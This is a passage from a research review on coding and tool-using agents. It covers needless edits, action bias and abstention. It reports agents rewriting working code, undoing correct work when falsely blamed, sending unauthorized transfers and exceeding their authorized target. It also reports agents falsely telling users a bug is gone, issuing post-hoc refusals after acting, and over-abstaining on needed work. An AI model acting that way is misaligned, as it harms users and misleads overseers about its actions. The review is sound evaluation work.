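Neither extended reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced the excess. Zhu and colleagues compared several models with and without reasoning. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of them, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. When the request included an instruction to preserve the original code, reasoning reduced the excess for Grok 4.3 but increased it for DeepSeek V3.2. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one, although larger models generally solved more problems.

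Stricter wording reduced the excess more. On Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it set a limit of three edited lines. The pass rate with the three-line limit was still slightly higher than with the plain request.

### Could the larger patches be better ones?

A high excess of code might reflect good engineering. An input check that no test requires could still prevent a crash later, and a bug can have more than one reasonable fix.

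Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of extra code in the 530 working repairs whose excess was at least 0.5. A repair could get several labels.

| Kind of over-edit | Share of repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad checks, validation or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of patching it |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed outputs, side effects or how the function alters its inputs |
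| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added extras such as plot decorations or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or hardcoded data |

Almost none of the smallest repairs received a label, so the categories seem to describe over-editing rather than editing in general. Five models independently labeled a sample and agreed well on every category except contract drift, where agreement was moderate.

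Contract drift is the hardest to defend as good engineering. One function wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 repaired it but also made it write them all as a single list. The tests passed, but another program that reads the file line by line could fail.

In a blinded audit that addressed the objection more directly, one annotator examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear, so 82.3% of the 96 clear cases contained unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5 to 88.6%). Roughly one in six of these large repairs was therefore a false alarm, but most of what the measure flags is over-editing. An unnecessary edit can still be harmless or even useful, and the audit doesn't count how many were.

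### A stricter count of needed and unneeded lines

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also planted bugs in working programs, but had language models write them. Their main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. Instead of measuring distance, they count lines:

precision = (edited lines that a fix needed) / (all edited lines)

recall = (bugs fixed) / (bugs planted)

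To check whether the model fixed a particular bug, the evaluation program repairs all the other bugs, applies the model's edit for that one, and runs the tests. It then searches the model's edit for the smallest part that still works. A fix can earn credit for up to two lines more than the reference fix, so a model that fixes a one-line bug in three lines is not penalized. A model that changes ten lines when one would do has a precision of 10%.

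All the models had instructions to make minimal edits, but GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed on 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%. More than half of the lines these two models edited were unrelated to the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often as GPT-5.1-Codex (75.7%) with a precision of 71.8%, so a high pass rate doesn't require low precision.

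These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Chai and colleagues removed programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. On the full set, precision was 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 78.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models did better on a second set of programs with larger bugs, some of them in files from real software projects. GPT-5.5 passed on 84.3% of these programs. Its precision, the share of edited lines that were needed, was 60.9%, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of 77.8%, so about a fifth of the lines they edited were still unneeded.

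Without the request for minimal edits, precision fell by 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Chai and colleagues infer that Gemini had kept its edits small largely because it was following instructions. The result fits what Zhu and colleagues found with their preservation request, though the effect here is much larger.

Chai and colleagues let models revise a failed repair up to three times, in some runs showing them the tests and error messages. The models fixed more bugs, mostly by changing more code, but their precision did not improve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best precision of the agent setups, at only about 50%.

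Chai and colleagues also inspected a sample of repairs that fixed every planted bug but included unneeded edits. In 66.8% of them, the model had altered code that was already correct. Another 13.7% had a correct fix that was longer than necessary, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% replaced the whole solution. Only 1.9% had low precision because the model had fixed a real bug in the reference solution. Larger patches can be better for that reason, but this seems to be rare.

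Needless edits can also break working code. Among repairs in the sample that failed the tests despite some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but broke something else.

### Real bugs and other people's code

Planted bugs have small fixes by design, and bugs in real projects may need larger ones. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) looked at 28 systems that repair bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems from open-source Python projects. It compared each successful patch with the one the project's developers had written. For the median system, the patches made 122% more changes than the developers' patches.

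Developers over-edit too, so their patches are a looser standard than a fix known to be the smallest possible. To get examples of concise patches for training, Luo and colleagues had a language model screen 11,821 developer patches, and it accepted only 4,109. If its judgments are roughly right, comparing models with developers understates how much the models over-edit.

Luo and colleagues also found that asking for a minimal patch hardly helped, which conflicts with the results on planted bugs. The systems' designs may explain the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a model answered one request about one short function. The repair systems often search a whole code base and refine a patch over many steps, and Luo and colleagues link both practices to larger patches. An instruction given at the start may have little influence on changes that accumulate later.

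Over-editing appears to be a minor reason why repairs fail. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, studied regression bugs, which appear when a change breaks something that used to work. They sorted 59 of GPT-4o's failed repairs by cause. "Over-repair" accounted for seven (11.9%), compared with 44.1% for wrong diagnosis. But this count leaves out correct repairs that changed too much, which the other studies mostly measure.

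In one of the seven, a program that decodes position messages needed a single check that enough data remained before it read a status value. GPT-4o added six checks across four read operations. One of these checks could make the program skip a time field without moving past its data, so it would then read part of the time as the status. The tests still passed because none of them covered an incomplete message.

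Models may also change more when the code comes from another model. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CROCODIL*. They took functions from open-source Rust projects and had five models each write their own version from a description. Every model then made the same requested change to every version. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern.

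Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to models changing unfamiliar code to bring it closer to their own style. One of their examples fits this explanation well: the model renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td", which had nothing to do with the task. But the smallest possible edit isn't known in this comparison, and each model successfully wrote a different set of functions, so some of the gap could come from differences between the tasks.

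### Training a model to make smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train over-editing away in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They damaged 4,141 programs from a separate collection with one to ten faults each, then compared four methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated the smallest fix.
- In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, they generated eight repairs of each program, discarded those that failed the tests, and had the model imitate the three closest to the reference repair.
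- For DPO, they also generated eight repairs and discarded the failures. The smallest remaining edit became the chosen output and the largest became the rejected one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs of each program and received a reward for each.

The reward was 0.1 minus the excess edit distance if the repair passed the tests, and −0.2 if it failed. A working repair as small as the reference therefore scores 0.1. The earlier example, with 50 needless tokens and an excess of 0.33, scores −0.23, slightly less than a repair that fails the tests.

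They tested the resulting models on the kinds of fault used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as "break" swapped for "continue". The last column shows how much the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, changed from its starting value of 32.6%.

| Method | Familiar faults: pass rate | Familiar faults: excess | New faults: pass rate | New faults: excess | General coding, points |
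|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reverse the faults it had seen almost perfectly, but the model did badly on new ones. It changed very little unnecessary code on the new faults, but that measurement covers only the minority of repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, with small edits on both familiar and new faults and no loss of general skill.

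Unlike one-sided edit data, the DPO pairs never included the unchanged input as an output, because both outputs had to pass the tests and the damaged program always failed them. The pairs taught the model to prefer small repairs to large ones, but didn't directly teach it to copy the input or to avoid copying it. On familiar faults, DPO kept edits even smaller than reinforcement learning did, but it was much less effective at keeping them small on new faults.

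A simpler rerun used exactly one fault per program in both training and testing, and included the untrained model for comparison. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the time with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning cut the excess to 0.024, with a pass rate of 75.3%. DPO cut it further, to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%. Some of that drop could come from likelihood displacement, because two repairs of the same short function share most of their tokens, but the experiment didn't test this. In the main setup, DPO-Positive, the variant that guards against displacement, did no better overall than DPO. It made smaller edits, with an excess of 0.064, but passed only 71.8% of the time.

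When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the tests, its excess on new faults was 0.189 and its pass rate was 73.5%. When the reward also penalized unneeded edits, the excess was 0.050 and the pass rate was 78.2%. A reward for correctness alone gives a one-token fix and a 60-line rewrite the same score if both pass the tests, so it doesn't favor the smaller one. A model trained this way can over-edit heavily even if that stage of training uses no preference pairs. The comparison doesn't show whether the correctness reward increased over-editing or simply failed to reduce it.

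The habit of making smaller edits carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. On the benchmark Defects4J, reinforcement learning reduced the average repair from 51.9 token edits to 35.3, while the pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. With so few successes, this is modest evidence. Zhu and colleagues also got nearly the full benefit by training only a small add-on to the model. They take this as a sign that the model can learn to prefer minimal edits without new coding skill.

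Luo and colleagues trained a second model to trim a repair system's patches, without changing the repair system itself. Their preference pairs compared a concise developer patch with a larger one, so again neither side was the untouched code. They also included 328 imitation examples in which the patch was already concise and the model should return it unchanged. Averaged over four repair systems, the patches made 242% more changes than the developers' patches before trimming and 4% more after it, and the systems solved at least as many problems as before. Luo and colleagues also tested alternatives, including prompting a model to shorten the patch and using models trained to make minimal repairs. These made patches smaller too, but solved between 49 and 217 fewer problems.

 

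A penalty on edit size can also push a model too far towards doing nothing. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest editor in their comparison, with a reward that multiplies two scores. One score is 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for still passing the old tests and up to 0.4 for passing the new ones. The other shrinks as the edit grows relative to the developer's own:

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D(model) / D(developer))

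where D is roughly the number of characters changed times the number of lines changed. A fully successful edit of the developer's size earns about 0.75. An unchanged function that still compiles and passes its old tests earns about 0.6, although it does nothing the user asked for. A fully successful edit with about 40% more characters and lines than the developer's earns no more than that.

The training cut the size of Olmo's edits by half or more and raised its success rate on other models' code, for instance from 16.9% to 19.1% on functions that Qwen3.5 had written. A prompt with strict instructions to change as little as possible did not consistently have these effects. Every task required an edit, but the trained model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged and skipped some simple renames that the untrained model had made correctly.

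Returning the input unchanged was always wrong in these tasks, because Zhong and colleagues had discarded functions that already passed the new tests. The programs that Zhu and colleagues used were all broken too, so an unchanged program always received a reward of −0.2. Both methods taught models to make smaller edits without showing them any code that was already correct.

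## Do coding agents leave the code alone when nothing needs fixing?

When there is a real bug to fix, agents may write less unneeded code than the size of their patches suggests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) undid the blocks of code in successful patches one at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, close to the share in developers' own patches. But agents that maintain software also receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed, which call for an empty patch. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can make up 49% of all bug reports, though not every duplicate concerns a bug that has already been fixed.

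### Reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed

The FixedBench benchmark consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fix already in place. An agent passes if it leaves the executable code unchanged.

The right answer is easy to find in the main test because the latest entry in the project's version history is the fix, and the agent can run the code straight away. Even so, five models made needless changes at the 35 to 65% rate mentioned earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B.

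When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the version history and left the agents to install the software themselves, the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Keeping the history and adding a test for the reported bug, which an agent could run and see pass, instead raised the shares to 72.7% and 70.0%. More than a quarter of the runs still ended in a needless edit.

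The score doesn't distinguish a redundant one-line check from a rewrite, and it doesn't show how often the edits did harm. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, sorted Sonnet 4.6's runs by behaviour and classified 87.1% of those with needless edits as fixing a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of those problems may have been real, but the maintainer would still have to review a patch for something nobody had reported.

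### Telling the agent that it may do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four prompts. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| What the agent received | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| The report, with an instruction to edit the code to address it | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| The report, with instructions to reproduce the bug first and then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
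| The same, but if the bug is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last two prompts both make the agent check whether the bug exists, but only the last covers the case where it doesn't. For GPT-5.4 mini, that addition raised correct abstention by 41 points. Without it, the instruction to check made things worse, perhaps because a command to fix the bug came straight after.

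The analysis of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggests that the addition affected whether the agent edited the code more than whether it recognized the existing fix. With the third prompt, the judge found that the agent acknowledged the fix in 159 of 200 runs (79.5%). It left the code alone in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it edited the code despite acknowledging that the bug was gone. With the fourth prompt, the agent acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and left the code alone in 161. The judge's labels are imperfect (about 80% precision and 75% recall against human labels), but its error rates would have to differ a lot between the two prompts to explain the contrast.

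When the agent got only the bug report, more of its needless edits came from not finding out that the bug was already fixed than from finding out and editing anyway. It acknowledged the fix in 25.7% of the runs that ended in a needless edit, compared with 90.8% of the runs in which it left the code alone. It was also about twice as likely to check the version history in the runs without a needless edit (63.8% against 31.4%).

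Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that what an agent takes to be success decides whether it edits, and they suspect the cause is training on tasks that nearly always need a change. But an agent that simply followed its prompts literally would produce the same pattern, because the third prompt requires a fix without exception and the fourth requires the agent to change nothing if the bug is absent. This can't explain the runs with only a bug report, since that prompt contains no added instruction to edit.

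An explicit way out also helped when agents could not finish a repair task without outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents given such tasks usually found enough evidence that they needed help, but often kept trying. Giving them a tool to ask for help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

More reasoning made little difference in FixedBench. As GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort rose from low to extra high, its rate of correct abstention went from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about seven points. In the main comparison, the same model scored 60.5% at extra high effort. The two measurements at that setting therefore differ by 5.3 points, more than the apparent 4.3-point gain from extra reasoning.

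### When the earlier fix was wrong

Instructing an agent to change nothing if the bug is gone is only safe if the agent can tell whether it is gone. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried to fix the bug and failed. They left its patch in the code and gave the agents the original bug report. Because these bugs still need fixing, leaving the code alone counts as over-abstention.

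| Model and prompt | No change when the bug was gone (correct) | No change when the fix was faulty (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, told to change nothing if the bug is absent | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to change nothing if the bug is absent | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets contain different tasks and the broken-code tasks are harder, being limited to bugs that GPT-5 nano had failed to fix. But nothing in the results suggests that these agents could tell a good fix from a bad one. The fourth prompt made them edit less in both cases, which matches the trade-off calculated earlier for a model that can't tell sound inputs from flawed ones.

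The fourth prompt prevented few successful repairs, because most of the edits it stopped would not have worked. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the half-fixed tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3%. With the prompt, they resolved 6.0% and 2.9%, and both drops are within the margin of error. Misinforming users may be the bigger problem. An agent that follows the prompt and wrongly decides that the bug is gone will tell the user so, and the user may close the report.

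The fourth prompt did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.5% of them with that prompt and 72.0% with the bug report alone, and GPT-5.4 mini also did slightly better with the prompt. The danger seems to be in code where an earlier attempt makes the bug look fixed.

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents update software documentation when it needs a change and leave it alone when it doesn't. Each agent saw a code change or a reported gap in the documentation, and had to update the documentation or abstain. In the main set, 82 items needed an update and 35 did not. GPT-5.5 attempted 79 of the 82 needed updates but correctly abstained on only 10 of the other 35 items. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly abstained on 30 but missed 17 needed updates. GLM 5.2, an open model, came closest to doing both well. It attempted 69 of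 the needed updates and correctly abstained on 29 items.

These agents were explicitly allowed to abstain, so a lack of permission can't explain GPT-5.5's 25 needless updates. The seven agents were 76% to 84% accurate overall, not much better than the 70% an agent would have scored by updating the documentation every time.

### Reviewing a change that has no defect

No one appears to have published a rerun of FixedBench on the models of autumn 2026, but Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested newer models on a related task. The agents reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) that each added a small feature to an open-source project. Wynter planted defects in 25 and left five correct. Three Anthropic models, running in Claude Code, reviewed each of the five correct pull requests five times, with instructions to fix any problems the change introduced and keep their edits minimal.

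| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Removed the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 21.6 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each changed the code in all 25 of their runs. Only Haiku 4.5, the smallest and oldest of the three models, ever left it unchanged. Fable 5.1, the largest, also changed the most lines, and in five runs it removed the feature that the pull request was meant to add.

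These rates are worse than those in FixedBench, but the tasks differ too much to show that newer models are more prone to needless edits. A bug report makes one specific claim, which an agent can check and find false. A request to review a change and fix any problems gives the agent no single claim to check, and it can find something to tidy in almost any code. Wynter suggests that the agents took the request as a sign that problems existed. The agents also had no way to compile the code or run its tests, so they couldn't confirm that it worked.

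The sample is small. The 25 runs cover only five pull requests, and runs on the same pull request tend to go the same way, so they provide much less evidence than 25 separate tests would. Wynter also counts the edits without judging their quality. Nine free code-checking tools reported no problems in the lines the five pull requests had changed, but some of the agents' edits could still have been reasonable improvements.

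Wynter is affiliated with the company that sells CodeAssure, a code checker that the study also tests. With the checker, the agents made no edits in 75 runs on the correct pull requests. This is weak evidence about the agents' judgment, because in those runs they were told to fix whatever the checker found, and it found nothing. Wynter acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the effect of the checker from that of the different instruction. The conflict of interest is also relevant to the runs without the checker, since poor results there make the product look better. However, Wynter has published the outcome of every run.

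Agents still made needless edits when they received comments from another AI reviewer. Given GitHub Copilot's comments on the same five pull requests, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

### Outdated instructions and false blame

A project's documentation can also prompt an agent to change working code. Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and teams often forget to update it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might specify "print" for progress messages while every module used Python's logging system. They then asked agents to add a feature, without mentioning conventions.

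OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. In those runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced a set of values called Column with plain text strings, and the tests could no longer find Column. Any other program that relied on Column would have broken too.

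Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 never rewrote existing code in this experiment. It usually wrote the new feature in the outdated style and pointed out the conflict in its reply. Yet the same model edited every correct pull request in Wynter's experiment, which suggests that needless editing depends heavily on the task.

I count the Codex rewrites as over-editing, but as only weak evidence of action bias. The task required new code, so doing nothing was never correct, and the file specified the other convention. An agent with no bias toward editing might rewrite the old modules just to follow the file. The remedy fits that explanation. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, giving existing code precedence over the documentation when the two disagree. Codex CLI then rewrote nothing in 80 runs, and its test pass rate rose from 78.8% to 100%.

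*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when someone blames their correct work for a fault it didn't cause. It has 365 tasks across six domains, and in every task the agent can't get the evidence that would settle the matter. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The files show that somebody approved the setting, and no replacement certificate exists. The agent should keep the setting and ask for more evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it, even though it recognised that this would take the site off its secure connection.

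Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues also tried requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work, which cut the rate from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models they tested. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so a rule that makes agents less willing to undo work can only improve the score. The rule also needs testing on true accusations, as FixedBench's half-fixed tasks show.

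### After the agent's own tests pass

An agent also has to decide when to stop working on a real bug. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the patch at each stage with tests the agent never saw. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B typically ran 18 more commands. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, most of this was extra checking and cleaning up, and in 80 to 87% of these runs it submitted the patch it already had.

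In another program, SWE-agent, the same model changed its patch after a passing test much more often, in 40% of the runs that an early-stopping rule would have ended. Stopping early would have lowered the share of bugs it resolved by 2.8 percentage points. An agent's own tests can miss part of a bug, so some further editing is justified even when the work looks finished. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so it would have resolved more bugs by stopping sooner.

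## Does the same bias reach agents that must decide whether to act at all?

When an agent that books travel or manages files ends a run with "nothing to do" and leaves the bookings, files and accounts it can reach as they were, it is doing much the same thing as a model that returns a text unchanged. The coding agents in FixedBench faced the simplest version of this choice, because the correct patch was empty.

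The analogy has limits. A user can throw away an editing model's single output, but an agent takes many steps, and some of them, such as sending money or deleting a file, can't be undone. The reason to stop may appear only after the agent has already changed something. Returning a good sentence unchanged completes an editing task, but an agent that does nothing usually has to explain why, so abstention can mean asking a question or declining the request, as well as reporting that nothing is needed.

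People can be biased towards acting or towards not acting. In *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues found that goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only about 6% of 286 penalty kicks, although staying there gave them the best chance of a save. They suggested that conceding a goal feels worse after standing still because goalkeepers are expected to dive. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron had earlier documented the opposite error in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Their participants hesitated to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to. Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

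### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of when agents decline to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where agents can use tools such as email, file storage and bank transfers. In one version of each task, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version changes a single detail in the request, the tools or the environment so that going ahead would be wrong. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

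In the altered version, the agent must decline or ask for clarification. It fails if it stops without saying anything, or if it carries out the action while expressing doubts.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts fails every version where action is wrong, and one that always refuses fails every version where action is right, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

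| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Sixteen of the 17 models did better when they should have acted than when they should have abstained. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, tied for the best paired accuracy but failed almost a quarter of the tasks in which it should have acted. Some of those failures may have come from abstaining too often, but others probably occurred because tasks with many steps are difficult.

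Multiplying the first two columns gives almost exactly the third. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.5% of 65.4% is 59.2%, and for Gemini 3 Flash the product is 40.0%. This would be expected if a model's success at completing a task were unrelated to whether it would recognise the flawed version. Liu and colleagues found the same when they compared results pair by pair, with an average correlation of −0.10 between the two kinds of success.

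Newer models don't reliably do better at both acting and abstaining. Later DeepSeek models and later models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series became more accurate on tasks that called for action but less accurate on tasks that called for abstention. Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points respectively, but the Gemini comparison is between the Flash model and the larger Pro, so that gain may reflect size as well as age.

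In 74% of failed runs on tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had received that reason in a tool's output and continued anyway. Similarly, in some FixedBench runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that a bug was gone and then edited the code. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, with an average paired accuracy of 67%, and worst when sources conflicted, at 28%. An agent cannot finish without the necessary tool, but it can still produce something that looks complete from conflicting sources.

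It's less clear that these agents have a preference for changing things. Half of the tasks asked only for information, such as a report or a check, and models abstained correctly on 61.8% of those, compared with 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change. If agents specifically preferred to change their environment, the gap should be wider. The figures fit a more general tendency to complete whatever the user requested. They are still worrying, because the agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do lasting damage.

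### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check that a suitable seat exists before cancelling. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user, who now had neither flight, that the rebooking had failed. In a version with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

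*AgentAbstain* uses the term post-hoc abstention for cases where an agent takes the critical action and then gives an answer that reads as a refusal. This has no counterpart in text editing, where a model's output is either the original or something else. Anyone who judged the agent only by its final message would credit it with restraint, so *AgentAbstain* checks both the message and the record of tool calls.

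Overall, agents abstained post hoc in only 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have abstained. On tasks that involved a real change, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models sent unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

Other failures were more common. In 19.7% of the runs, the agent acted without objecting. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong. The second group also counts as failures, so part of the gap between acting and abstaining reflects poor communication rather than unwanted action.

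Requiring agents to ask before irreversible steps would help with the flight but not with a report based on the wrong document, because nothing irreversible happens until somebody relies on the report.

### A game in which some players should stay put

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which it often helps to keep the same move. Each player in a group submits a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. The game ends when the total is right or after 15 rounds. Repeating the previous number is equivalent to a no-change output.

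If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total rises by 90 and ends up 60 too high. If only one player adds 30 and the others keep their numbers, the group hits the target in the next round.

Human groups partly discovered this. In games where players learned the size of the error, 4% of players in small groups kept one number for a whole game, compared with 19% in the largest groups. No model did so in any condition. Many models changed their number in nearly every round, even as the group came close to the target. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in one step, while groups of models corrected about 139% and overshot.

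The extra switching didn't always make the models slower than people. In groups of two or three who knew the size of the error, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups made up of a single model needed between 5.0 and 11.3. But when players learned only "too high" or "too low", groups of DeepSeek-V3 that reasoned before answering took 6.7 rounds, compared with 9.3 for people. While the total is wrong, somebody has to change, so a high rate of switching is weaker evidence of action bias than an edit to code that already works. The models, which included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the standards of 2026.

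Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to switch less. The model received a reward for keeping its number if another model judged the stated reason coherent, and no reward for changing the number. The chance that it kept its number rose from near zero to almost 100%.

Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, which solved more games and needed fewer rounds. This makes sense because a group whose members never move can't correct a wrong total. The reward never favoured a switch, so it could teach the model to stay more often but not to recognise when it should. Further training replaced too much switching with too much staying. Too many no-change pairs would similarly lead an editor that can't tell sound text from flawed text to leave flaws uncorrected.

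### When should an assistant interrupt?

Some assistants watch what a user is doing and offer help unasked, so they must keep deciding whether to speak. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on records of desktop activity. Recall here is the share of opportunities to help that the assistant took, and precision falls when it raises false alarms.

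The models erred in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted too often, with a recall of 99% and a precision of 15%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the stronger models in the test, missed many openings because they over-abstained, with recalls of 52% and 71%.

Adding a small trained controller, which chose when to speak and supplied relevant context, raised Qwen's precision to 57% and the recall of the other two above 97%. The controller raised F1, which weights precision and recall equally, by 16.7 points on average, but better timing explains only part of this gain. When the researchers let the assistant speak at every event and kept the rest of the set-up, average F1 was only 3.2 points lower than with the full controller. The training data also consisted mostly of moments that called for help. A benchmark that penalizes constant suggestions so little can't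 show how an assistant would behave when the user wants to be left alone for hours.

*AgentAbstain* counts asking for clarification as a correct way to abstain, but questions take up the user's time. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) capped customer-service agents at one to three questions per task. This cut the burden on users by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions, so many of the questions were unnecessary. For the same burden on the user, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others did.

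Training can help an assistant avoid both errors. *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026) describes a system that monitors a stream of sound and alerts the user to whatever they asked it to listen for. On recordings unlike its training data, it caught 96.7% of the moments when a relevant sound began, while rival methods alerted far too often or far too rarely. Its remaining weakness was failing to stay silent when it should, which its developers attribute to a lack of variety in the training data.

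### What developers report about over-eager agents

AI developers also test for a more dangerous kind of unwanted action, where an agent exceeds its authority to finish a job. OpenAI built one such test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none.

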